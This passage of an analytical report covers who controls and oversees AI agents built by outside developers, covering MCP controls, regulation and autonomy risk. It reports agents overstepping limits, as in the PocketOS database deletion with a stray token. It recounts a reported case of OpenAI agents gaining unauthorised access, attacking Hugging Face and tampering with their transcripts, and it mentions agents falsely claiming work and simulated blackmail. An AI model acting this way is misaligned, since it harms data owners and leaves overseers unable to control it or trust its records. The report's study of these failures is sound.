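The replacement can also cost more. OpenAI suggests that users of GPT-5 mini switch to GPT-6.1 Terra, whose input price is four times GPT-5 mini's and whose output price is 2.5 times as high. If handling a complaint takes 20,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, a thousand complaints would cost $7 with GPT-5 mini and $25 with Terra. The smaller GPT-6 Luna would cost only $2.50, if it is good enough for the job.

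The $18 increase matters less to the shop than the time its staff spend checking that the new model still refuses invalid claims. They may also have to change some code. GPT-5 accepted a reasoning setting called `minimal`, which Terra doesn't have, and Terra can call tools only through OpenAI's Responses API. The recommended replacement can also change during the notice period. In mid-November, TecAdmin listed GPT-6.1 Sol as the successor to GPT-5, but by early December OpenAI was recommending GPT-6.2 Sol.

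These retirements reduce the extra work of switching developers. If the shop has to retest its agent every year or so anyway, it can test Claude and Gemini at the same time, using the same past complaints. A builder without such test cases has much more trouble comparing models, whichever protocol or SDK it uses.

#### Harnesses and hosting

OpenAI designed its newer harness for its own models, which gives builders a reason to stay with those models. But builders who start with a harness that works with any model can switch models more easily later, and judging by Liu and Han's results, they probably give up little performance on ordinary coding tasks.

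Builders depend most on a hosting company when it also supplies the model and the harness. OpenAI's Workspace Agents run only OpenAI's models, so a company that wants to use Claude has to rebuild its agents on another platform. Microsoft's Copilot Studio offers models from several companies, so its customers can change models more easily, but they still depend on Microsoft for the rest of the platform.

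Sandboxes are easier to replace, at least with OpenAI's SDK, whose manifests work with several providers. The shop's event logs, stored credentials and paused jobs are harder to move, because each platform keeps them in its own way.

### Are open-weight models a way out?

A builder can download an open-weight model and run it on its own servers. The model's developer can't retire that copy, raise its price or cut off access after a takeover. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones.

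Many business agents could tolerate a delay of that length. If Epoch's estimate is about right, companies in mid-2026 could have downloaded a better model than the year-old one that Copilot Studio used by default. The refund agent reads a short message and chooses between two tools, so a good open-weight model can probably run it.

The gap is larger on difficult work. In Liu and Han's comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 solved far more of the hard programming tasks than the open-weight DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whichever harness they used. Flash isn't necessarily the strongest open-weight model, so this may overstate the gap. But a company that sells a coding agent could lose customers to a rival with the better model, even if it expected to catch up in four months.

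Builders can reduce this dependence by using open-weight models, as Cursor did when it based its own coding model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor has since told two US House committees that it would look into phasing out Chinese open-weight models, according to UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*, which relays a CNBC report. The committees concluded that no US open model offers the price and performance the market needs.

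The committees' report also proposes banning Chinese models from federal computer systems and from work on federal contracts. If the government adopts the ban, a builder with federal customers could keep its downloaded copy of a Chinese model but not use it for those customers. The report recommends a national programme to develop American open-weight models, which would give such builders an alternative. Builders also depend on somebody continuing to release new models. A copy downloaded in 2026 will still run in 2028, but by then it may be far behind what competitors use.

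The shop doesn't have servers with suitable chips to run a model, or anyone to keep them running during the January sales. Most small builders would pay a hosting company to run the model for them. They would then depend on that company, though less than on OpenAI or Anthropic, because other hosts can run the same model.

The shop would also have to replace the services that come with a frontier developer's API, such as hosted web search and file search. It would still be subject to Google's rules, which apply to any agent that uses Workspace. An open-weight model on the shop's own machine could write the customer a good email about her refund, but under the current public tools, an employee would still have to send it.

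## Who is responsible for the safety of agents that outsiders build?

When an outside builder's agent does harm, several companies have usually had a chance to prevent it. On 24 April 2026, PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when a login credential didn't match. To fix this, the agent deleted a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host, and that volume held the live database.

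According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, the agent found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also let its holder delete volumes. In Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane says the company restored a three-month-old copy and that he spent hours helping customers reconstruct newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data.

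### Who could have stopped the deletion?

| Role | In this case | What it could see | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Anthropic | The text sent to the model and the command it wrote | Train the model to ask before deleting anything |
| Harness author | Cursor | The command, before it ran | Hold it for approval, or hide files outside the task |
| Platform and tool publisher | Railway | A deletion request with a valid token | Delay the deletion, or issue narrower tokens |
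| Deploying company | PocketOS | Its own tokens and backups | Store the token elsewhere and keep a recent separate backup |
| User | Whoever assigned the task | The task and the agent's messages | Watch the run and stop it |

Anthropic's model wrote the command, but the command didn't show that the volume was live or how powerful the token was. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, describes the general problem, which is that a model's safety filters can't detect the later effects of a tool call and a firewall can't detect the intent behind it. Training can make a model more likely to ask first but can't guarantee that it will.

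Cursor's harness could have enforced a limit. The agent did have written rules. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, it quoted one against running destructive git commands unless asked (git is a program that tracks changes to code). Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* concludes that rules in prompts don't work as enforceable controls. That seems right, and the rule as quoted didn't mention databases. The agent's explanation is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because it is also model output.

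An SDK author would have had less chance to intervene than Cursor did. SDK code runs on the builder's machines, so its author may not see a particular run at all and can help mainly by choosing safe defaults.

Railway admits several faults in its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway's dashboard gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted the volume at once. The company offered tokens limited to one project, but its setup process made a broad token the easiest to create. It has since added the 48-hour delay to the API. It also recommends its MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and claims that these make it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That claim is too strong, because an agent can misuse a permitted tool, or bypass the MCP server if it finds an old token on disk.

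Crane blamed Cursor, Claude and Railway. Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* that people online mostly blamed Crane. Both sides have a point. PocketOS was the only party that knew how much its customers relied on the database, and a recent backup stored elsewhere would have limited the damage whatever the agent did. But Railway's delay would have protected every customer, including those who didn't know what their tokens could do.

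I think the most responsibility should fall on whoever can enforce a limit at the point where the harm happens, because that limit works even when the model makes a mistake. In the refund example, that is mostly the shop. It wrote `submit_refund_request`, so it can make the function reject any payment over $50 that lacks an employee's approval, a check that no model developer or SDK author can add for it.

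### What companies disclose about their agents

A builder needs to know which safeguards a product already has before deciding what to add. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight pieces of safety information, such as sandboxing and outside testing, about each of the 30 products in their index. They found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. The share missing was 66% for enterprise platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products.

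Only four products, all from frontier developers, had a system card (a report on risks and tests) for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Buyers of other products may find a card for the underlying model, but it can't show what happens when someone connects that model to a payment function. Staufer and colleagues warn that such cards may falsely reassure buyers and regulators, because much of an agent's behaviour depends on its tools, memory and permissions.

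Companies were somewhat more likely to publish results from capability tests than from safety tests. Nine of the 30 products had capability results, while 25 had no published results from internal safety tests and 23 had no information on testing by outsiders. HubSpot reported that an outside firm had tried to break into Breeze, but published neither the methods nor the results.

Platforms for building agents tend to leave safeguards to the customer. Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's AgentKit generally offered guardrails as optional modules and gave little information about built-in protection. Seven of the 13 enterprise platforms described ways to set up guardrails but no sandboxing or other containment. Platforms can't foresee every use of their agents, and customers can't inspect the model, so each may assume the other has dealt with a risk.

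These findings describe documents that were public at the end of 2025, and some companies may run tests that they don't publish. Those tests can make a product safer, but they don't help the shop's manager decide whether she needs her own guardrail.

### Most MCP applications don't wait for approval

The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that applications make clear which tools the model can use. But the developer of each host application decides whether to follow these recommendations.

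Many developers don't require approval. In July 2026, Majeed and colleagues reported which controls they had found in the code of 1,723 open-source applications that use MCP servers:

| Control | Share of applications |
|---|---|
| Logs at least some MCP activity | 90.8% |
| Lets the user enable or disable servers or tools in advance | 77.2% |
| Waits for the user's approval before a tool runs | 37.2% |

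The most common setup, found in 40.0% of applications, had logging and a list of enabled tools but no approval step. Another 20.0% had neither a list nor an approval step, so the model could call any connected tool. Most of those kept logs, which can help someone investigate a bad refund but can't prevent it. Only 3.5% of applications had none of the three controls.

The chat program NextChat passes the model's request straight to the server and records it, while ChatMCP, another chat program, opens a window that stays on the screen until the user allows or cancels the request.

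Not all of the 62.8% of applications without an approval step are dangerous. Some may connect only to tools that read data, and about a fifth of the sample is software for building and testing AI systems. The study gives a program with ten GitHub stars the same weight as one with thousands of users, and it leaves out commercial products. A language model did most of the classification, with 96.5% accuracy in a check of 30 applications.

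An approval step may also do little. The program 5ire lets users approve a tool permanently, and someone who sees forty requests an hour will probably stop reading them. The shop's rule of asking only about refunds over $50 is better, because an employee sees fewer requests and each one matters. To write such a rule, a programmer must know which tools take actions and how much harm each can do. The developer of a general chat program that connects to any server can't know this in advance.

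### Why shared tools carry shared weaknesses

An MCP server on someone's own computer normally runs with that person's permissions. If the shop's accountant installs a server to tidy her spreadsheets, it may be able to read the payroll files too. The MCP specification warns that tools can run arbitrary code and need to be treated with caution.

Even a server with narrow permissions can return text that contains a prompt injection, and a model has no fully reliable way to tell which parts of its input to obey. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, lists this failure to separate input from instructions among MCP's weaknesses, along with poorly designed privileges.

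A homemade connector can have the same faults, but a fault in a popular MCP server reaches every agent that uses it, and a small number of servers receive most downloads. A repair can also reach all those agents if their owners install it.

Programmers have better ways to manage ordinary code libraries than MCP servers. A program usually lists its libraries in a file with a standard name, and a scanner can compare that list with a database of known faults. Majeed and colleagues found no standard file name for listing MCP servers. The most common, `mcp.json`, appears in only 30.7% of the applications that list their servers in a file, and MCP servers have no vulnerability database. Scanning is also less informative for an agent, because the model decides during the run which tools to call.

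The July 2026 version of the MCP specification requires servers to reject mismatched headers and clients to check which login server sent a response. These rules cover messages and logins, but not whether anyone approved a tool call. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, Mohiuddin argues that the specification contains no binding security requirements, which is an exaggeration.

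Leaving approval to implementers lets a hospital and a hobbyist choose different controls. It also puts careful developers at a disadvantage to careless ones, because every approval makes a product slower to use. The shop can't tell from a product's support for MCP which controls its developer chose.

### Agents that a company doesn't know it has

Employees can also install or write agents without telling anyone. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a vendor's scan of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. The same vendor claims that security teams see only about a third of their organisation's AI use. It sells tools for finding the rest, so this figure may overstate the problem or be unrepresentative, but it is easy to believe that the problem exists.

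Suppose the shop's warehouse manager writes a forty-line script that sends stock figures to a model and runs the commands it returns. The script has no installer, so a list of installed software won't include it. A network monitor shows an encrypted connection, perhaps to a relay with an unfamiliar name. A monitor that flags programs that contact a server and then run commands will catch the script, but also every program that downloads and installs an update.

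Canale and Soulis call such a program a "behavioural twin" because it behaves like an agent but contacts an ordinary service instead of a model. Their detector for Windows computers looks for a process that contacts a known model service and runs commands. They tested it on one workstation with 12 artificial agents and nine harmless workloads, repeating the test five times. Two simpler rules that did not check which service a process contacted flagged every twin. The new detector flagged no twins and found every agent in most of its runs.

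The scanner did much worse with an agent that ran intermittently, which it detected in about one scan in three. It also can't detect agents inside a virtual machine or in a provider's cloud, which excludes most of the enterprise platforms. The experiment helps show why detection is hard, but it didn't measure how many unsanctioned agents real companies have.

#### How unapproved tools could multiply

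Canale and Soulis also argue that unapproved tools could multiply, because an agent can write scripts and automations, some of which are agents too. They model the number of unapproved tools, X, from one month to the next:

X(next month) = (1 − δ + σφ) · X + ρA

Here δ is the share of tools that disappear each month because the company removes them or people abandon them. φ is the share of tools that are themselves agents, and each of these agents creates σ new tools a month. A is the number of employees who use unapproved agents, and each of them creates ρ tools a month. If σφ is greater than δ, the number of tools grows exponentially even if no more employees start using agents.

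In one of Canale and Soulis's examples, 5% of the unapproved tools disappear each month while the agents among them add 10%, so the total grows exponentially. If 15% disappear each month instead, the exponential growth stops, but the total still settles at ten unapproved tools per employee. Canale and Soulis invented these numbers to show how the model works. They know of no measurement of σ, and without one nobody can say whether any company is near the threshold for exponential growth.

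#### Seeing what known agents do

A security team that finds an agent may still not know what it is doing. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains that ordinary security software records that a program wrote a file, but not the prompt or tool call that led to it. Uber built a sensor that reconstructs each session from the records that Cursor, Cline and Claude Code keep on employees' computers. If an employee asks for a summary of a support ticket and the agent reads her login keys, the security team can see the mismatch.

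The sensor has run on more than 7,200 machines and helped find hundreds of exposed credentials. Because it relies on records from known tools, it would probably miss the warehouse manager's script. It also collects employees' prompts, which Canale and Soulis's detector is designed not to read. A company that wants to know why its agents act as they do has to accept some surveillance of the people who use them. Few small companies have the staff to build such a system.

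### What contracts and laws require

Many outside builders have to follow the model developer's usage policy. OpenAI's policy, revised in October 2025, bans customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment, credit and medicine without human review. Anthropic's, revised in September 2025, requires a qualified professional to review certain consumer uses in fields such as law and health care, and requires the builder to disclose that AI is used. Neither rule seems to cover an $84 refund or the deletion of a booking database.

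A model developer can close the account of a builder who breaks its policy. But it mainly sees the text that passes through its model, which often doesn't show whether a person later reviewed a decision. It has even less control over an open-weight model running on someone else's server.

#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding, and it gives different duties to the companies that make models, the companies that make systems from them, and the organisations that use those systems:

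| Role under the Act | Example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Anthropic | Document the model and tell builders what it can and can't do; for the most capable models, also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |
| Provider of an AI system | A company that develops an agent and offers or uses it under its own name | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI; for high-risk systems, also manage risks and make human oversight possible |
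| Deployer | A company that uses an agent in its work | Support its staff's understanding of AI; for high-risk systems, also follow the instructions, assign people to oversee the system and keep logs |

If the shop is in the EU and builds its own refund agent, it is both the system's provider and its deployer, so it must make sure customers know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Staufer and colleagues found no documented default disclosure for 21 of the 30 products they studied, and enterprise platforms generally leave disclosure to the businesses that use them. A shop that expects its platform to display the notice could break the law without realising it.

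The high-risk rules cover uses such as selecting job applicants and assessing people's credit, and had not taken effect by late 2026. Even when they do, they won't cover the refund agent, and probably won't cover PocketOS's coding agent. The Act sorts systems mainly by their purpose, so an agent with an ordinary purpose and very broad permissions can fall outside its strictest rules.

Tool publishers have few duties under the Act. Those who supply components for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information it needs, but the rule exempts people who publish free, open-source tools. An individual who puts an MCP server on GitHub under an open-source licence therefore doesn't need such an agreement with a company that uses it to screen job applicants. The exemption protects volunteers from obligations they couldn't meet, but it leaves the company to check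 the server itself.

#### Standards in the United States

The United States has no comparable federal law. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, and its work on agents covers security, identity and authorization. NIST's standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. They would affect the shop mainly if its insurer or payment company required it to follow them.

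Good standards could still help in a case like PocketOS's, for example by making tokens with narrow permissions the default. A standard for Railway's side of the connection would also protect customers whose agents come from companies that ignore the standard.

### Identifying agents and watching public tools

An agent identifier shows a website or service that a request comes from an agent, and possibly whose agent it is. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan, Ezell and colleagues considered identifiers alongside activity logs and real-time monitoring. An identifier could let the shop's supplier limit how much an unknown agent may order, or contact the right company when an agent misbehaves.

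At the end of 2025, only seven of the 30 products in the Index published stable labels and network addresses that websites could check to identify them. Six used labels resembling the Chrome browser's, so their requests looked like a person's. ChatGPT Agent was the only one to sign its requests so that websites could verify where they came from.

The objections to identifiers are serious. A malicious builder can leave the identifier out, and a valid one, like a signed Agent Card, doesn't show that the agent is safe. Identifiers can also make it easier to track people through their agents, and a large company can use them to shut out competitors. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because Perplexity's Comet browser agent didn't identify itself. Perplexity argues that an agent fetching pages for a user is like a human assistant, so websites shouldn't treat it as an automated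 crawler. Amazon has a legitimate interest in knowing what is using its site, but it also sells through that site and has reasons to keep other companies' shopping agents away.

Identifiers would also have to be part of the credential to be much use in a case like PocketOS's. The agent used an ordinary token, so Railway's API treated its request like one from any other program. If Railway had issued separate tokens for agents, it could have delayed only the deletions made with those tokens, but the agent could still have used the older token it found on disk.

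Stein proposes that governments monitor public tools as well as models. For instance, a regulator could have noticed the 34-fold rise in servers with payment tools in Stein's data, then examined the most popular ones. Because downloads are concentrated, reviewing a few dozen servers would cover much of the recorded use.

But registries leave out private servers, and closely monitoring public ones might lead some builders to stop publishing their code. Monitoring also wouldn't have given any warning about PocketOS, because the agent sent a web request directly to Railway, with a token already on the computer, instead of using an MCP server.

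## Does wider agent building raise the risk from autonomous AI?

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database made an ordinary mistake with a powerful token. Some writers on AI risk have a larger worry, which is that easy agent building will put strongly autonomous agents into the world even if the most careful companies refuse to make them. The argument has four premises:

1. Some developers might decline to build strongly autonomous agents because they consider them too dangerous.
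2. Shared protocols, software kits and platforms let many other people build such agents.
3. With enough builders, some will build them.
4. Those agents could cause serious harm, or help to build successors that are more autonomous still.

If all four are true, wider agent building raises the risk from autonomous AI whatever the careful developers do.

### Why people might prefer agents to tools

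In the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that somebody will build such agents. The essay responds to Holden Karnofsky's proposal that AI could remain a tool, like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user. Gwern argues that agents will outcompete such tools for two reasons.

Having people check each step slows a process down, so there is an economic reason to remove the checks. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the time a process takes, speeding up all the other steps can make it at most 1/*h* times as fast. In Gwern's example, a human overseer takes up half the time of a trading algorithm's decisions, so a faster algorithm can at most double the speed of those decisions. If an employee's approval takes nine of the ten minutes needed for a refund, a faster model can save at most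 one minute, while dropping the approval saves nine.

The other reason is that acting helps a system learn. An agent can choose which data to examine, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to try next. It can also decline to act, so with enough experience the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool. Gwern expects laws and fear of disasters to slow the adoption of agents, but thinks some people "will inevitably choose to use agents" because preferences differ.

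The short post *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool asked for the best plan might recommend using itself as an agent, since it may be the most effective resource its owner has. Coding agents can already do something similar by writing a program that calls a model when a user asks them to automate a job.

### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that the risk to people grows with the control they give up. The four researchers worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. They rank systems by what the model controls:

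| Level | What the model controls | Example in the refund shop |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing in the program's flow | Summarises a complaint for an employee |
| Router | Which path the program takes | Sends a complaint to returns or to delivery |
| Tool call | Which function runs, and with what arguments | Fills in the order number and amount |
| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next and when to stop | Looks up the order, pays and closes the case |
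| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Writes its own program to settle complaints |

Mitchell and colleagues weighed the benefits and risks of agent autonomy for values such as efficiency, privacy and safety. An accurate agent saves more time when it needs less guidance, but they found that risks to safety, privacy and security grow with each level of autonomy. At the first four levels, programmers control the code an agent can use and can block contact with outsiders, whereas an agent that writes its own code can cause a breach that its developers didn't foresee. They found no clear benefit from full autonomy and recommended semi-autonomous systems that people can still partly control.

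The paper gives two definitions of "fully autonomous". Its text reserves the term for systems that write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", while its table requires only that the model create and run new code. Claude Code is fully autonomous under the table's definition, and it is hard to maintain that it has no clear benefit. Under the text's stricter definition, an agent in a good sandbox isn't fully autonomous, so an agent's level depends on limits that the outside builder sets. The paper bases its ratings on a review of literature and product claims, not on measurements of harm.

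### Drexler's alternative

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) offers a more hopeful picture, in which AI takes the form of services that each perform a bounded task. A large enough collection, including the service of developing new ones, could do anything a single general agent could, so companies and armies would have little practical reason to build a general agent with broad goals of its own. Drexler argues that services are also easier to control, because people can test each component separately, limit its information and computing power, and have independent systems check its work.

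The refund shop fits this picture well, because it wants valid complaints settled and an agent with wider goals would be no more useful to it. MCP servers also resemble Drexler's services, since each offers a fixed set of functions. But one general model now chooses among those functions and plans the work, whereas Drexler expected general ability to come from many specialised systems.

Drexler concedes that advanced services would lower the barriers to building dangerous general agents, that they could empower bad actors, and that there is "no bright line" between the safe services and the unsafe agents. He considers agents that pursue open-ended goals, such as maximising money, an especially difficult problem. The refund shop could make such an agent without changing the loop, by replacing "If the complaint is valid, refund it" with "Make as much money as you can" and adding a browser and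 a payment tool. The new agent would probably be bad at making money, but only the model's training, its limited ability and the shop's permissions would keep it from doing harm.

### Do the leading developers hold back?

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from the online supplement to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes companies as trying to make AI agentic because their users want it and it makes business sense. The first premise instead suggests that companies are careful and that other people undo their restraint.

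The record mostly supports that description. Mitchell and colleagues noted in February 2025 that technology companies had held back from releasing agents that make purchases on their own. Eighteen months later, Google and PayPal were extending A2A to shopping, with safeguards.

Frontier developers also use highly autonomous agents themselves. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The paper's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic.

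Developers' policies do ban particular uses, such as making some high-stakes decisions without human review, and an outside builder can ignore those bans. The premise is therefore true of specific practices but not of strong autonomy in general. That weakens the argument, because if the leading developers build very autonomous agents anyway, outside builders add to an existing risk instead of creating one that restraint would have prevented.

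### Does the infrastructure make agents more autonomous?

Stein distinguishes between an agent's autonomy, the complexity of the goals it can pursue, and its action space (the things it can do). Tools determine only the action space. Autonomy depends on how someone configures the agent. Claude Code, for example, has a mode that skips permission requests. The ability to pursue complex goals depends on the model, its context window and its memory.

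The Model Context Protocol (MCP) mainly widens what an agent can do. Software development kits (SDKs) and hosted platforms affect autonomy more, because they save an agent's progress and let it start without a user present. The builder still decides which actions need approval, and the agent's ability to plan comes mostly from the model.

Trends in public tools support the premise with respect to agents' action space. Action tools' share of downloads has more than doubled since late 2024, and AI now helps write most new MCP servers. Stein warns that once agents build tools for other agents, the number of tools may grow faster than people can oversee. Such growth would give agents more ways to act without making their models better at planning.

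Outside builders rent the most capable models they use from developers, who can try to withdraw access, as OpenAI did with Cursor. But a developer has to notice a dangerous agent before cutting it off, and this control doesn't extend to open-weight models.

The infrastructure also matters least to experienced programmers, who could do the most with it but could have written their own harnesses without it. The people it newly enables to build agents are therefore probably less skilled. They seem unlikely to design a dangerous agent on purpose but are more likely to give one the wrong permissions by accident.

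### How many builders does it take?

Suppose each builder has the same small chance, *p*, of making a dangerously autonomous agent, and that builders act independently. The chance that at least one of *n* builders does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table uses an invented *p* of 1 in 10,000:

| Builders | Chance that at least one builds it | Expected number who do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
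| 10,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 10 |

This is why Gwern's word "inevitably" is plausible. Ten careful companies can keep their own chance of building such an agent low, but they can't do the same for 100,000 other builders. With that many builders, adding more hardly changes the chance that someone builds one, though it still increases how many people do.

The risk from autonomous AI depends much more on what the available models can do than on how many people are willing to build agents with them. People were giving AutoGPT broad goals in 2023, and it did little harm because it worked so badly.

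Builders also share models and default settings, so they don't act independently. Stein points out that a fault in a widely used model reaches every agent built on it. Good defaults spread the same way. If a platform requires approval for payments unless the builder turns that requirement off, *p* falls for every customer who keeps the default. This could improve safety more than halving the number of customers would.

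Most outside builders seem to want fairly limited agents. In the survey of practitioners that Stein cites, most of those who deploy agents let them take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. The AI Agent Index can't be used to confirm this, because Staufer and colleagues deliberately left out narrow agents. But the argument that wider agent building raises the risk requires only a few builders to want less limited agents.

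The forum post *LLMs as a planning overhang* agrees that people will make agents anyway, "because ML researchers love making things". Models that only answer questions are becoming better planners, so agents built on them later will be more capable from the start. The post therefore considers speeding up work on agents and slowing down work on the models. On this view, it is better for agents to delete databases now, while they are weak, if people learn from the failures. Railway did learn from PocketOS and delayed deletions made through its API. But the models have kept improving too, so at best only the faster work on agents has happened.

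### Misuse, mistakes and loss of control

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign run largely by an AI agent. Stein cites other cases in which criminals manipulated agents into leaking sensitive information or transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. Agents in ordinary use have also exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records by mistake.

An agent with the power to act can cause this kind of harm through criminal use or error, even if its model isn't superhuman. More agents create more opportunities for both, so wider agent building almost certainly raises this part of the risk, although better permissions could reduce the harm per agent.

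There is less evidence for larger disasters. Misaligned agents, which pursue goals their users didn't intend, have blackmailed people, but only in simulations. Stein also says that many financial agents could cause a bank run by withdrawing money at once, but that such dangers are mostly theoretical so far.

The most serious documented loss of control in 2026 involved agents run by a leading developer, OpenAI. Chan and colleagues describe how OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents a set of hacking tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without authorization and broke into Hugging Face. They also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own work.

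That did not require an outside builder. OpenAI had the models, the computing power to run over a thousand agents at once, and a reason to test their hacking ability. This suggests that the most serious failures appear first where the most capable models run in large numbers, and it counts against the idea that risk comes mainly from the spread of agent building.

The case is weaker evidence about what happens later, because outside builders may be able to rent or download models of similar ability within months, and few of them could monitor a thousand agents. A small company might also fail to notice such an incident, or keep quiet about it, so public reports may understate outside builders' share of the failures.

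### What can an outside team do in AI research?

According to the last premise, agents could also help build more autonomous successors. Building an agent means writing software around an existing model, while training a more capable model takes data, researchers and a lot of computing power. An outsider with an SDK and an API key can improve the harness, tools and instructions, and can fine-tune some models on the developer's terms, but can't download Claude or GPT to use as the starting point for a stronger model.

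#### Agents can do the engineering

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested how far a well-funded outside team could get with rented models. They took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a harness that works with different companies' models. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in Anthropic API credit, web access and rented graphics chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

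The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven team members who answered a question about it beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

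But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped promising ideas after small tests, and they answered harsh reviews by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Each spent less than half of its API credit. The team repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex and got a similar result.

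Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues also say they don't know how much frontier progress depends on open-ended questions. Much of it may come from improving a known score, which agents do better than open-ended work. The researchers cite experiments in which agents beat human experts at training small models faster, using weaker models to train stronger ones, and improving the software for an automated research loop. Prime Intellect and Weco, which ran two of these experiments, are not frontier developers, so outside teams can already automate some AI research on a small scale.

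*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents by having each write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. The Claude and GPT models ran in their developers' SDKs. None of the follow-ups met all the conditions the original scientists had set. Of the 135 follow-ups, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent had never done or reported numbers that contradicted the records. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 11 of its 15 papers passing the check, but it also did the grading, which may have helped it.

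Most of these papers aren't about AI, so the evidence is indirect, but it suggests that agents are more useful to a team that checks their work than to one that hopes to leave a research programme running unattended.

#### Computing power

Chan and colleagues explain how automated research could speed itself up. AI systems do more of the research, which produces better AI systems, which do still more. Progress accelerates if *r*, the returns to research effort, is above 1, because the growth in AI researchers then outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. They cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 18 months.

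Computing power is one possible constraint, and outsiders have far less of it than frontier developers. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches the level of top researchers at today's running costs, a single frontier developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) calls computing power "a clear gating factor" and reports leading AI researchers' estimate that there would probably be less progress than there is today if the world's most brilliant people all worked at one frontier company with a hundredth of the computing power.

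*Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) describes the same gap from a university's perspective. Physicists can do a lot with agents on a good laptop or workstation, but they lack easy access to the larger machines that AI experiments require.

This obstacle could shrink. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed, partly because researchers can sometimes predict from very small experiments how a method will work at full scale. If those predictions improve, an outside team could discover a better training method on a modest budget, but it would still need a frontier developer's computers to train a leading model with it. Outside builders are therefore more likely to speed up the next generation of models by publishing ideas that the leading companies use than by training those models themselves.

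For now, the danger of AI building more autonomous successors is mostly inside the frontier companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* warns that a misaligned automated researcher with enough access and resources could influence future generations of AI. Chan and colleagues add that companies use such systems internally first, so much research could be automated without outsiders seeing it.

They also mention that spreading AI more widely could help stop one company or government from gaining unchecked power. Agent SDKs offer only weak protection of this kind, because a builder who rents a model can't counter a developer that keeps a better one for itself and can close the builder's account.

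### Do common standards make oversight easier?

If every agent used its own private connectors, outsiders would have little idea what agents can do. Public MCP servers give some early warning of new capabilities. Stein notes that an unofficial server for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI added calendar tools to their chatbots in April and August 2025. Stein tracked payment tools as part of a trial with the UK's financial authorities, so at least one government has tried this kind of monitoring.

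Standards also give companies a convenient place to set limits. A refund cap set at the shop's gateway applies to every agent that uses its MCP server, whichever model or SDK the builder chose.

Monitoring every public MCP server would not have warned a regulator of the worst incidents. It would have missed the attack by OpenAI's agents, because they communicated over an improvised message board, and it would also have missed the deletion at PocketOS.

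A builder who wants to avoid attention can easily do without MCP, since agents can often work about as well by typing commands. Oversight through MCP therefore works best for builders who accept it. They probably make up the large majority, and a shared format for logs and limits can help them prevent or trace ordinary mistakes.

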